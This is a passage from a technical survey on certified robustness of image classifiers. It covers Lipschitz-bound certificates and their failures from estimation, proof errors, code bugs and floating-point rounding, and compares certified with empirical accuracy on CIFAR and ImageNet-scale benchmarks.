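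The networks in their CIFAR-10 comparison have at most about four million parameters. Datasets with more classes would also make the certificate slower, because it needs the gradient of the score difference for every rival class that a faster bound cannot rule out, and ImageNet has 999 rivals per image. Two overviews from 2026 contain no evidence that curvature certificates have scaled further. However, Luo and colleagues organise certification around global and local Lipschitz bounds, and the tutorial by Brau and colleagues centres on Lipschitz-bounded layers, so both could have missed separate work on curvature.

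## Certificates that do not hold

A certificate is loose if its radius is smaller than the image's true robust radius, and unsound if its radius is larger. For an image with a true robust radius of 0.5, a certified radius of 0.1 is loose and one of 0.6 is unsound. Once a certifier issues unsound certificates, its certified accuracy is no longer a lower bound on true robust accuracy.

A loose bound can hide an unsound calculation. If a program uses a Lipschitz constant that is 10% too small, the certificate is false only when the rest of the calculation has less than 10% slack at that image. An ordinarily trained network can have a product bound thousands of times too large, so a 10% error goes unnoticed. Networks built for tight bounds have much less slack, sometimes at most 14%.

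### Estimates in place of bounds

Hein and Andriushchenko's local certificate divides a score difference by its steepest gradient in a ball around the image. That maximum is hard to compute for a deep network, so Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, estimated it from samples. Their score, CLEVER, takes four steps for each rival class:

1. Draw 1,024 random points from a ball of radius 5 around the image, compute the length of the gradient at each, and keep the largest.
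2. Repeat this 500 times to obtain 500 maxima.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima. Extreme-value theory allows three limiting forms for the distribution of a maximum, and this is the one with a finite upper end. That end serves as the estimate of the local Lipschitz constant.
4. Divide the score difference by the estimate, and cap the result at 5.

The method runs on full-size ImageNet networks, but its output is not a lower bound on the true robust radius. On Inception-v3, Weng and colleagues found adversarial examples closer than the Euclidean score for 25% of images when the attack targeted the least likely class and 15% when it targeted the runner-up. For two other ImageNet networks, the share was at most 4%. They considered the errors fairly small. But on a CIFAR-10 network with one hidden layer, the average score against the runner-up was 0.599, while the attack succeeded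 at an average distance of 0.262.

The position of the samples may explain part of the error. In d dimensions, a ball with half the radius has 2⁻ᵈ of the volume. For an MNIST image this is about 10⁻²³⁶, so practically every uniform sample lies more than half the radius (2.5) from the image, farther than most adversarial examples. As a result, a steep region close to the image has no influence on the fit.

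Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, constructed a case in which the estimate fails completely. He took an undefended network and added a first step that rounds every pixel value up to the next of 255 levels. Rounding hardly changes an ordinary image, so the network stays as fragile as before. But the network with rounding is flat between levels, so its gradient is zero at almost every point. The estimated Lipschitz constant is therefore zero, and the CLEVER score rises to its cap.

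CLEVER is meant only for Lipschitz functions, and a staircase is not one, so Goodfellow replaced each jump with a narrow ramp. Narrower ramps are steeper, so the true Lipschitz constant grows, but random samples land on them less often. He also pointed out that a gradient can round to zero in an ordinary network when units saturate, and that CLEVER gives no warning when this happens.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, replied that the score is a tool for designers who know how their network processes its input and can therefore compute gradients as if the rounding step were the identity function. They tested this on a 121-layer ImageNet network. Reducing pixel values to 3 bits lowered the average score against the runner-up class from 0.142 to 0.102, and JPEG compression lowered it to 0.115, so neither inflated it.

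The reply deals with masking that the user knows about, and Goodfellow had already conceded that such a user might get reasonable estimates. It does not help when nobody has noticed the masking, and it does not turn the estimate into a bound. The same paper derives a second-order score from the curvature certificate's formula, but it samples the curvature too. Finlay and Oberman's estimated error term has the same weakness, as does the surrogate that the Wasserstein method computes when the inner problem is not concave.

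### Power iteration and Gram iteration

The product bound is proven, but a program may compute it from estimates of the layers' spectral norms. *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (2024) describes power iteration, the power method introduced earlier, as an efficient way to compute the bound. This method approaches a matrix's spectral norm from below. If it underestimates the norm by 0.5% in each of 20 layers, the computed product is 0.995²⁰ ≈ 0.905 times the correct value, and every certified radius is about 10% too large.

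The usual stopping rule, which ends the iteration when the result hardly changes, does not prevent this. Suppose W has singular values 2 and 1, and the starting vector has components 0.001 and 1 along the two corresponding directions. The first three steps return about 1.0000, 1.0004 and 1.006. A program with a tolerance of 1% would stop by then, with an estimate of about half the true norm. Such a start is unlucky for a matrix with two columns, but in a layer with 3,072 inputs a random vector typically has only about 1/55 of its length along any given direction.

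Delattre, Barthélemy and Allauzen (2024), in *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings*, use Gram iteration, which approaches the spectral norm from above. The method repeatedly replaces W with WᵀW, which squares every singular value, so the largest one increasingly dominates the rest. After t replacements, it computes the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and takes the 2ᵗ-th root to undo the squaring. The result is never too low because the Frobenius norm is never smaller than the spectral norm.

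For singular values 2 and 1, the bounds are

√5 ≈ 2.236, 17^(1/4) ≈ 2.031, 257^(1/8) ≈ 2.001.

Stopping early therefore gives a bound that is loose but still valid. *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (2023), which introduced the method, proves that convergence is nearly quadratic unless the two largest singular values are equal, in which case the error only halves at each step. The extreme case is an orthogonal matrix, whose singular values are all equal. Even then, the bound for a 512 × 512 matrix is less than 0.1% too large after 12 steps.

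### The norm of the wrong operator

An exact spectral norm may not bound a layer's Lipschitz constant if it is computed for the wrong matrix. A convolution slides a small kernel across the image, and it is easy to rearrange the kernel's weights into a small matrix and compute that matrix's norm instead. Consider a 3 × 3 kernel with one input channel, one output channel and 1/3 in every position. As a matrix it is a single row of nine entries, with norm √(9 · 1/9) = 1. But if every pixel of an image has the value 1 and the edges wrap around, every output value is 9 · 1/3 = 3, and the convolution's Lipschitz constant is 3.

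The small matrix describes how one output value depends on one patch of the image, but each pixel belongs to nine overlapping patches, so the squared lengths of the patches add up to nine times the squared length of the image. A 3 × 3 convolution can therefore stretch distances by up to three times the norm of its small matrix, and the kernel above reaches this limit. With ten such layers, a certifier that used the small matrices would compute a Lipschitz constant of 1 instead of 3¹⁰ = 59,049.

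When a convolution wraps around the image's edges, the Fourier transform gives the correct norm, which is the largest spectral norm among the convolution's per-frequency matrices. Most practical networks instead pad the image with zeros, which gives a different operator whose norm can be larger. For example, a filter on a row of three pixels might subtract each pixel's left neighbour from it. With wrap-around, the outputs are x₁ − x₃, x₂ − x₁ and x₃ − x₂, and the norm is √3 ≈ 1.732. With zero padding, the first output is just x₁, and the norm is about 1.802. The Fourier calculation is therefore about 4% too low for the padded layer.

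The norm also depends on the size of the image. On four pixels with wrap-around, the same filter has norm 2, so a value computed on a small image may not be valid on a larger one. These differences shrink as the image grows. Delattre and colleagues bound the gaps between image sizes and between the two kinds of padding, and they extend Gram iteration to zero-padded layers by convolving the kernel with itself. A simpler safe method is to add enough zeros to the image that the filter reads only zeros where it wraps around, then compute the circular norm at that size. For the three-pixel filter, this means computing the norm on four pixels, which gives a bound of 2.

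Truncated series, such as the one in skew orthogonal convolutions, cause a smaller error of the same kind. If the skew-symmetric operator A has norm 1 and the series for its exponential stops after A²/2, the layer can stretch vectors by up to 11.8%, compared with 0.09% if the series continues to the fifth power. The omitted terms have norm at most aᴷ⁺¹/(K+1)!, where a is the norm of A and K is the last power included. For a = 1 and K = 5 this is 1/720, so twenty such layers together have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1.03. A certifier that divides by this bound is sound, but it needs an upper bound on a, which again requires the norm of a convolution.

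### A false step in a proof

LipSDP's supposedly most accurate variant couples pairs of units. *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (Pauli, Koch and colleagues, 2020) showed that the inequality this coupling relies on is false.

LipSDP's slope constraint, Δa(Δz − Δa) ≥ 0, relates the changes in one unit's input and output. The coupled variant assumed the same inequality for the difference between two units:

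(Δa₁ − Δa₂) · ((Δz₁ − Δz₂) − (Δa₁ − Δa₂)) ≥ 0.

Suppose the input of one ReLU moves from −1.5 to 0 and the input of a second moves from 0 to 1, so Δz₁ = 1.5 and Δz₂ = 1. The first ReLU outputs 0 throughout and the second outputs its input unchanged, so Δa₁ = 0 and Δa₂ = 1. The left-hand side is then (−1) · (0.5 + 1) = −1.5, which is negative.

A network with one input and two tanh units shows the consequence. Its output is

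tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1) − 0.5,

which resembles a cosine near 0 and has a steepest slope of about 0.93. Both units have the same input weight, so Δz₁ always equals Δz₂. The coupling inequality then reduces to −(Δa₁ − Δa₂)² ≥ 0, which would force both outputs to change by the same amount and the network's output to stay constant. Pauli and colleagues found that the semidefinite program accepts an arbitrarily small Lipschitz bound for this network.

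Fazlyab and colleagues had reported that the coupled variant's upper bounds on the Lipschitz constant nearly matched their lower bound. This match is evidence of tightness only if the upper bounds are valid, because an invalid method can return a small number for any network.

The variants with one weight per unit or per layer use only the single-unit inequality and remain valid. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* states LipSDP in this restricted form. Two years after the counterexample, Xue and colleagues still describe the matrix of weights as dense and use a version with entries in a band around the diagonal. If those entries couple units as in the original, the counterexample applies to this version too, because its two units are neighbours. If the band has width zero, the matrix is diagonal and the counterexample does not apply.

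### Faults in a certifier's code

In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) examined the published code for GloRo, which trains a network with an artificial "not certified" class. They found three faults that an attacker could exploit.

The first cause is a bug in the code that calculates Lipschitz constants for layers with small weights. Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary MNIST network with 98.45% accuracy and no protection against attacks. They then repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last. The two changes cancel, so the true constants stayed essentially the same, but the code eventually computed very small ones. It reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at a Euclidean radius of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682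 certified images out of the 10,000 in the test set, so the network's true robust accuracy was at most 13.2%.

Someone could publish such a network with a high certified accuracy, and anyone who checked it with the same code would get the same false result. An attacker who controls only the initial weights can also exploit the bug, because its effect can persist through robust training.

The second fault is in the final comparison. The code certified any input whose class scores were all equal. Such an input lies on a decision boundary, where an arbitrarily small change can decide the prediction. Tobler and colleagues used gradient descent to find inputs whose scores were all zero, and the code certified them at every radius they chose. The correct test requires a margin strictly larger than the product of the Lipschitz constant and the radius, so a margin of zero always fails.

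The third fault comes from rounding inside the certifier. If the weights are tiny enough, the computed Lipschitz constant rounds to zero, and the formula then allows any radius.

Tobler and colleagues reported the two bugs to the developers and wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language whose tools check proofs about code. The replacement uses Gram iteration instead of power iteration and stores numbers as exact fractions, which removes all three faults. However, its proof assumes that the network computes with exact real numbers, and deployed networks round at every step.

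### Rounding in the network itself

Most networks run in float32, which keeps 24 significant binary digits, so rounding can change the result of each operation by up to about 6 × 10⁻⁸ of its size. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested whether these rounding errors are enough to refute certificates from the verified Dafny program. The certificates covered fully connected ReLU networks for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10.

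His first search allowed any radius. It started at a test image, used the DeepFool attack to cross the decision boundary, and then repeatedly halved the segment back towards the image. This led to pairs of points very close to the boundary, one certified and the other classified differently by the network as it actually runs. The search stopped after 30 such pairs per network. The points are still recognisable images, but the radii are minuscule and depend on the number format:

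| Format | Significant binary digits | Radii of the false certificates |
|---|---|---|
| float16 | 11 | 4 × 10⁻⁴ to 9 × 10⁻³ |
| float32 | 24 | 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| float64 | 53 | 10⁻¹⁶ to 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The second search used the standard radii of 0.3, 0.25 and 0.141 and only images with ordinary 8-bit pixel values. For every certified test image, a PGD attack searched within the radius for an image that the float32 network classifies differently. It found none for any of the three networks. This suggests that no such images exist but does not prove it, because the attack could have missed some.

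Murray then changed the networks' biases, the constants that each layer adds. In the MNIST network, he added 1,000,000 to the output of every unit in the last hidden layer and set the output layer's biases to subtract the effect. In exact arithmetic, the two changes almost cancel. Biases do not affect Lipschitz constants, so the certifier's calculation is unchanged. In float32, however, numbers near 1,000,000 are spaced 0.0625 apart, so hidden values of 0.30 and 0.32 both become 1,000,000.3125 after the addition. Summing such large numbers in the output layer adds further errors.

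| Network | Added bias | Certificates refuted at the standard radius | Share of certified images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,000,000 | 24 | 0.25% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 3,000,000 | 204 | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,000,000 | 370 | 7.9% |

The altered MNIST network still classifies 98.33% of test images correctly, compared with 98.40% before, and the other two networks lose less than two percentage points, so ordinary accuracy tests would raise little suspicion. The true numbers of false certificates may be higher because the search is incomplete.

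### Why looseness does not absorb rounding

A certificate that is several times too small can still fail because of rounding error, since the slack in the certificate shrinks with the radius and the rounding error does not. Suppose a certifier uses L = 2 for a score difference whose true slope is 1. At radius ε it requires a margin of 2ε, but a real perturbation can reduce the margin by at most ε, which leaves a slack of ε. At ε = 0.3 the slack is 0.3, far more than float32 rounding error in an ordinary network. At ε = 10⁻⁷ it is only 10⁻⁷. Rounding a score between 1 and 2 once can change it by 6 × 10⁻⁸, and the comparison involves four rounded scores, two at the original input and two at the perturbed one. Their combined error can reach 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, which is enough to reverse the prediction.

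A larger Lipschitz constant would not solve the problem, because the rounded network has no Lipschitz constant. Its output changes in jumps that do not shrink as the two inputs get closer together. Goodfellow made the same point about CLEVER in 2018, noting that every function on a digital computer is either constant or not Lipschitz.

Murray separates the protection at the standard radii into two parts: the amount by which an image's margin exceeds the requirement, and the amount by which the requirement exceeds the real fall in the margin. A certificate can fail only if the combined rounding errors at the two images exceed the sum of these parts. The altered biases increase the rounding errors by about six orders of magnitude but leave both parts almost unchanged. A certifier that assumes exact arithmetic cannot distinguish the altered network from the original.

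### A check that allows for rounding

Murray's repaired certifier keeps the Lipschitz constant of the exact network and subtracts a separate allowance for rounding. For a rival class j, it certifies the image x at radius ε if

M_j(x) − L_j·ε − E_x − E_ball > 0.

M_j(x) is the score difference that the float32 network produces at x, and L_j bounds how fast the exact difference can change. E_x bounds the rounding error in the difference at x, and E_ball bounds it at every point within ε of x. In the proof, switching from the float32 network to the exact one at x changes the difference by at most E_x. Moving to any other point in the ball then changes it by at most L_j·ε, and switching back to the float32 network there changes it by at most E_ball.

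The program computes the two allowances layer by layer:

1. It bounds the length of the list of values entering each layer. The first bound is the length of the image plus ε, and each layer multiplies the bound by its spectral norm and adds the length of its biases.
2. It bounds the new rounding error of the layer. This error grows with the number of inputs, the precision of the format, the length from step 1 and the spectral norm of the matrix of absolute weights. The absolute values are necessary because positive and negative products can cancel in a sum while their rounding errors add up.
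3. It carries the error from earlier layers forward, multiplied by slightly more than the layer's spectral norm.
4. In the last layer, it converts the accumulated error into an error in each score difference.

The repaired certifier also checks that no value can exceed the largest number in the format. Step 1 uses the altered biases, which make the allowances so large that the repaired certifier certifies nothing at the standard radii on the networks with those biases. It also rejects every false certificate from the first search.

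The allowances rely on true upper bounds for the spectral norms. Tobler and colleagues compute these bounds with exact fractions, which takes tens of hours for the first layer of the CIFAR-10 network. Murray instead runs Gram iteration in float64 and adds a proven bound on the rounding error at each step, which takes 19.5 seconds for the whole network.

Subtracting the allowances lowers certified accuracy somewhat. The table gives accuracies in percent for float32 networks. The last column shows results for a second certifier, which runs a float64 copy of the network on each image, measures how far the two copies differ, and replaces some of the worst-case bounds with these measurements and a proven limit on their error. HIGGS is a tabular particle-physics dataset, and the two EMNIST tasks classify handwritten characters into 62 and 47 classes.

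| Dataset | Radius | Clean | Certified, rounding ignored | Certified, rounding included | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.40 | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.25 | 89.10 | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 57.74 | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 |
| HIGGS | 0.1 | 71.91 | 62.69 | 59.13 | 61.97 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 0.3 | 83.07 | 75.37 | 74.54 | 75.01 |
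| EMNIST, 47 classes | 0.3 | 83.59 | 71.25 | 68.33 | 70.06 |

The certifier loses less than four points everywhere except on CIFAR-10, where it loses 19 without measurements and about 8 with them. The rounding allowance grows with the length of the image, while the allowance for perturbations grows with the radius, and a CIFAR-10 image is on average about 207 times as long as its radius, compared with 35 times for an EMNIST image. Network size does not explain the difference, because the 62-class EMNIST network has the same hidden layers and loses less than one point. The attack on these CIFAR-10 certificates found no counterexample, so many of the lost certificates may be true even though the worst-case analysis cannot prove them.

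Other methods can lose a much larger share of their certified accuracy when they account for rounding. GPUPoly, a verifier that propagates linear bounds, has a certified accuracy of 41.26% on the same CIFAR-10 network when it ignores the network's float32 rounding and 3.00% when it includes most of that rounding. These accuracies are not directly comparable with those in the table because GPUPoly covers a smaller set of perturbations, in the maximum norm. GPUPoly adds a rounding term to every product in its analysis, and these terms grow through the layers.

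A machine has checked the proofs behind the repaired certifier, but not the roughly 2,000 lines of Python that implement it. The GloRo bugs were in this kind of unverified code. Murray tested the part of the Python that assumes exact arithmetic against the verified program, and the two gave identical results on the three image networks.

### Training and running in low precision

Large networks often use formats with fewer digits than float32 to save memory and time. Training in such a format does not by itself invalidate a certificate, since the certificate applies to the finished weights. Float32 can represent every float16 number exactly, so one can train in float16, copy the weights to float32, compute their norms with a sound method and run the network in float32.

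The norms must be computed from the stored weights. LipNeXt's certificate, for example, relies on orthogonal matrices, and rounding the entries of an orthogonal matrix generally destroys orthogonality. Storing the weights in bfloat16, which keeps 8 significant binary digits, can change each entry by up to 1/256 of its size. For a matrix with 1,024 rows and columns, this could raise the spectral norm from 1 to at most 1.125. The typical error is much smaller because the rounding errors partly cancel, but a certificate based on an assumed norm of 1 is still unproven.

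The problem is harder to fix when the network runs in low precision. In float16, Murray's certifier certifies no image on any of the networks, with or without measurements. Its error bound becomes useless as the number of inputs to a layer approaches 2,048, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. By the same formula, the limit for bfloat16 is only 256 inputs. Float16 certificates at the standard radii could still be correct, since the certifier only failed to prove them. But the false certificates in the first search reached a radius of 9 × 10⁻³, only about 16 times smaller than the CIFAR-10 radius of 0.141, so the safety margin is much smaller than in float32.

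Many accelerators multiply float16 numbers but sum the products in float32, which removes much of the error. Murray expects that modelling this would make sound certification possible in low precision, but his theory does not yet cover it or kernels that fuse several operations. A certificate also applies to only one way of running the network. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity built networks with hidden behaviour triggered only by a particular summation order or precision. A user who certifies a network in float32 and then deploys a compressed copy has to certify the copy separately.

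## Certified against empirical accuracy on image benchmarks

We need the true robust radius to tell how much of the gap between certified and empirical accuracy comes from a loose certificate and how much from a weak attack. This radius can be computed for very simple classifiers.

### Where the true radius is known

For the score difference max(x₁, x₂) discussed earlier, the certified radius at a point with positive coordinates is the larger coordinate, and the true radius is the distance to (0, 0). Suppose the test points are spread evenly over the square between (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the classifier labels them all correctly. At radius ε, the points without a certificate fill a square of side ε, but the vulnerable points fill only a quarter of a disc of radius ε.

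An attack that takes a single step of length ε against the gradient lowers only the larger coordinate of each point. The other coordinate stays positive, so the attack never succeeds. PGD with many small steps lowers the two coordinates in turn and comes close to the true figure.

| Radius | Certified accuracy | True robust accuracy | Accuracy under the single-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 93.8% | 95.1% | 100% |
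| 0.5 | 75.0% | 80.4% | 100% |

At radius 0.5, the 25-point gap between certified and empirical accuracy consists of 5.4 points from the loose certificate and 19.6 from the weak attack. Doubling the radius quadruples both parts.

For image networks, the true robustness radius is known only in special cases, such as the MNIST images on which Singla and Feizi's curvature certificate is exact. For most networks, certified and empirical accuracy give only lower and upper bounds on the true robust accuracy, such as 77% and 84% for the MNIST network in *SDP-CROWN*.

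Mangal and colleagues note that complete verifiers have difficulty scaling to modern networks. The paired measurements below, on CIFAR-10 and larger datasets, come from two groups that compared certificates with attacks without running a complete verifier. The gaps between certified and empirical accuracy are therefore upper bounds on how loose the certificates are.

### What MNIST hides

On MNIST, images of different digits tend to lie far apart, so a classifier can have large margins without steep slopes. Before accounting for rounding, the certified accuracy of Murray's MNIST network at a Euclidean radius of 0.3 was only 3 percentage points below its clean accuracy. The gap for his CIFAR-10 network was about 22 points at less than half that radius.

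Clean accuracy on MNIST is so high that it barely distinguishes training methods, which is why the experiment by Sinha and colleagues could not reveal a large drop in accuracy.

At the larger radius of 1.58, Singla and Feizi's best MNIST network had a certified accuracy of only about 70%. A perturbation of this length, spread evenly over all 784 pixels, changes each pixel by about 14 of the 255 steps between black and white. On CIFAR-10, a perturbation of length 36/255 spread evenly over the image changes each color value by only 0.65 of a step.

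### One network, certified and attacked

Hu, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*, measured both accuracies at three Euclidean radii. They extended LiResNet, the architecture with linear residual branches, by adding eight fully connected layers of 2,048 units with orthogonal weights. To turn a square matrix V into an orthogonal one, the program finds a lower triangular matrix C with CCᵀ = VVᵀ, the Cholesky decomposition, and uses W = C⁻¹V. Then

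WWᵀ = C⁻¹(VVᵀ)C⁻ᵀ = C⁻¹(CCᵀ)C⁻ᵀ = I.

The new layers apply this to I + V, so they start near the identity when V is small, which helps train many in a row. The resulting network is called CHORD LiResNet.

The table shows its certified accuracy and its accuracy under AutoAttack. The table also includes two earlier 1-Lipschitz designs, CPL and SLL, where the clean accuracies indicate that both measurements come from the same network. Each cell gives certified accuracy, then accuracy under attack, in percent.

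| Dataset | Network | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CPL XL | 78.5 | 64.4 / 71.3 | – | – |
| CIFAR-10 | SLL X-Large | 73.3 | 65.8 / 70.3 | 58.4 / 65.4 | 51.3 / 60.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | CHORD LiResNet | 87.0 | 78.1 / 82.3 | 66.6 / 76.4 | 53.5 / 69.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | CPL XL | 47.8 | 33.4 / 39.1 | – | – |
| CIFAR-100 | CHORD LiResNet | 62.1 | 50.1 / 55.5 | 38.5 / 48.7 | 29.0 / 42.2 |
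| Tiny-ImageNet | CHORD LiResNet | 48.4 | 37.0 / 42.9 | 26.8 / 38.1 | 18.6 / 33.7 |

At 36/255, the gaps are between 4.2 and 6.9 points, so even a perfect verifier could add at most that much to these certified accuracies. For the original GloRo network on CIFAR-10, Hu, Leino and colleagues list a clean accuracy of 77.0% and a certified accuracy of 58.4%, but no accuracy under attack. Without that figure, the network's gap could be anything up to 18.6 points.

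The SLL row is less reliable than the others. Hu, Leino and colleagues found that the public SLL code produced layers that were not Lipschitz. They used a corrected version in their experiments, but the SLL row comes from earlier publications. For a network with the same name and clean accuracy, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson list lower certified accuracies of 64.8%, 55.7% and 47.1%, without explaining the difference. These figures widen the gap at 108/255 from 8.9 to 13.1 points.

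A small gap between certified and empirical accuracy does not make a network robust. At a perturbation radius of 36/255, Entesari and colleagues' curvature network with a 1.3-point gap had a certified accuracy about 31 points lower than CHORD LiResNet's.

Hu, Leino and colleagues point out that their certified accuracy is higher than the accuracy of earlier Lipschitz networks under attack. This holds on all three datasets at 36/255 but on none of them at 108/255. On CIFAR-10, they certify 78.1% of the images at 36/255, while the earlier networks classify at most 71.3% correctly under attack. At 108/255, they certify 53.5%, less than SLL's 60.2% accuracy under attack.

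### Why the gap grows with the radius

The gap between empirical and certified accuracy for CHORD LiResNet on CIFAR-10 grows from 4.2 points at 36/255 to 9.8 at 72/255 and 16.1 at 108/255. The gap can grow like this even if the certificate does not become proportionally looser. If every certified radius were the true radius divided by the same factor k, certified accuracy at radius ε would equal true robust accuracy at radius kε. As long as accuracy falls at a steady rate with the radius, the difference between the accuracies at ε and kε grows in proportion to ε.

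The table allows a rough estimate of k. On CIFAR-10, 78.1% of the images have a certificate at 36/255. Accuracy under attack falls to 78.1% at a radius of about 62/255, interpolating between the measurements at 36/255 and 72/255, so k ≈ 1.7. The certified accuracy at 72/255 also gives about 1.7, although this requires extending the attack curve slightly beyond 108/255. At 36/255, the same calculation gives about 1.8 on CIFAR-100 and 2.3 on Tiny-ImageNet.

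These factors compare whole test sets rather than individual images, and a stronger attack would lower them. They are still similar to the median ratio of 1.72 that Tsuzuku and colleagues measured on their small margin-trained network. The gap can't keep growing with the radius, because both accuracies eventually reach zero.

### LiST and the choice of L

Chiron and colleagues studied how accuracy depends on the maximum Lipschitz constant L allowed for a network. They trained ResNet-18 networks with orthogonal layers at several fixed values of L. They also proposed Lipschitz Scaling Training (LiST), which finds L during training and is designed to produce calibrated networks, where, for example, about 80% of predictions made with 80% confidence are correct.

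LiST uses temperature scaling, a standard way to calibrate a finished network by dividing all its scores by a number T. If the network is too confident, the best T is above 1. Like any rescaling of the scores, temperature scaling leaves the certified radius unchanged. LiST instead applies the correction to the constraint under which training continues:

1. Train for one epoch with the current L.
2. Find the best T on images held out from training.
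3. Replace L with L/T and repeat until L stops changing.
4. Fix L and continue training with the held-out images included.

On CIFAR-10, L settled near 35 from starting values between 0.01 and 10. As in other margin losses, an offset in the loss handicaps the correct class, which makes the network more robust but reduces its clean accuracy.

The table gives percentages on CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs. The certified and attack columns use different radii, so subtracting one from the other does not give the gap between certified and empirical accuracy.

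| Training | Clean | Certified, 36/255 | AutoAttack, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L = 1 | 63.14 | 55.89 | 47.45 |
| L = 4 | 78.17 | 62.12 | 51.80 |
| L = 16 | 85.49 | 47.20 | 46.14 |
| L = 32 | 86.73 | 30.83 | 41.93 |
| L = 128 | 88.55 | 0.77 | 32.76 |
| LiST, no offset | 86.59 | 34.52 | 43.29 |
| LiST, offset 3 | 76.93 | 63.06 | 53.04 |
| Ordinary training | 92.95 | – | 0.28 |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 86.99 | – | 61.88 |

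The figures still bound the gap between empirical and certified accuracy at 36/255. An image classified correctly under every attack at 0.5 is also classified correctly at the smaller radius, unless the attacks at 0.5 missed a nearby adversarial example. For L = 128, accuracy under attack at 36/255 should therefore be at least 32.76%. This puts the gap at 32 points or more for L = 128, and the same reasoning gives at least 11 points for L = 32. For L = 1, the gap is at most 7.25 points, the difference between clean and certified accuracy.

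A certificate at radius 36/255 requires a margin of √2 · L · 36/255, which is 0.2 for L = 1, 6.4 for L = 32 and 25.6 for L = 128. Cross-entropy is almost flat well before a margin of 25.6. With two classes, the loss is already below 0.00005 at a margin of 10, so further training barely enlarges the margin. This would explain why hardly any images are certified at L = 128, although about a third are still classified correctly under an attack at more than three times the radius.

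In a separate experiment, Chiron and colleagues trained LiST on 10,000 images instead of 50,000, and L settled at 15.7 instead of 34.7. Certified accuracy at 36/255 rose from 25.78% to 37.58%, while accuracy under attack at 0.5 hardly changed (41.51% and 41.12%) and clean accuracy fell by 9.5 points. The smaller L made more images certifiable without making the network more resistant to the attack at 0.5.

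The LiST figures are not fully consistent, however. Certified accuracy with the full training set is 25.78% in this experiment, but it is 34.52% (standard deviation 1.76) in the main results for what appears to be the same setting. The clean accuracies differ by only 0.3 points. Chiron and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy.

### The margin around a single image

Brau and colleagues showed the difference in slope between a ResNet-56 and a 1-Lipschitz network near one CIFAR-10 image. They plotted the margin on a plane through the image, spanned by the direction in which the margin falls fastest and a random perpendicular direction. The ResNet-56's margin falls from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07. Any valid Lipschitz bound on the margin must therefore be at least the average slope over that distance, about 146.

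The 1-Lipschitz network certifies a radius of about 0.24 around the same image, so its true radius is more than three times that of the ResNet-56. A perturbation of size 36/255, or 0.141, can change the ResNet-56's prediction but provably can't change the 1-Lipschitz network's. At 0.5, the usual radius for AutoAttack, the certificate no longer applies, and only an attack or a complete verifier could give more information. A single image also can't show how often such differences occur. The LiST experiments are better evidence of that, with accuracies under AutoAttack of 0.28% for ordinary training and 47.45% for L = 1.

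### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, Lai and colleagues introduced BRONet, which makes its layers orthogonal with the formula

W = I − 2θ(θᵀθ)⁻¹θᵀ.

This matrix reverses the part of its input that lies in the column space of θ and leaves the rest unchanged, so it preserves length. Brau and colleagues also describe BRONet's loss as putting less weight on images whose margins already comfortably exceed the target.

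LipNeXt followed in 2026. It replaces convolutions with shifts and uses much larger networks. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson report the following accuracies, in percent, for the two designs. The CHORD LiResNet rows repeat the certified figures from above. "Generated" marks networks trained with additional images generated by a diffusion model.

| Dataset | Network | Parameters | Generated | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
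|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68M | no | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 64M | no | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 256M | no | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | CHORD LiResNet | 83M | yes | 87.0 | 78.1 | 66.6 | 53.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68M | yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 256M | yes | 88.2 | 79.2 | 68.0 | 54.9 |
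| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 512M | yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet | 68M | no | 54.3 | 40.2 | 29.1 | 20.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 64M | no | 53.3 | 41.3 | 30.5 | 21.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 256M | no | 57.4 | 44.1 | 31.9 | 22.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | CHORD LiResNet | 83M | yes | 62.1 | 50.1 | 38.5 | 29.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet | 68M | yes | 61.6 | 49.1 | 37.7 | 27.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 256M | yes | 62.1 | 51.2 | 38.5 | 27.5 |
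| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 512M | yes | 63.6 | 55.2 | 39.2 | 28.3 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | BRONet | 75M | no | 41.2 | 29.0 | 19.0 | 12.1 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | LipNeXt | 64M | no | 42.5 | 32.0 | 21.8 | 15.2 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | LipNeXt | 256M | no | 45.5 | 35.0 | 25.9 | 18.0 |
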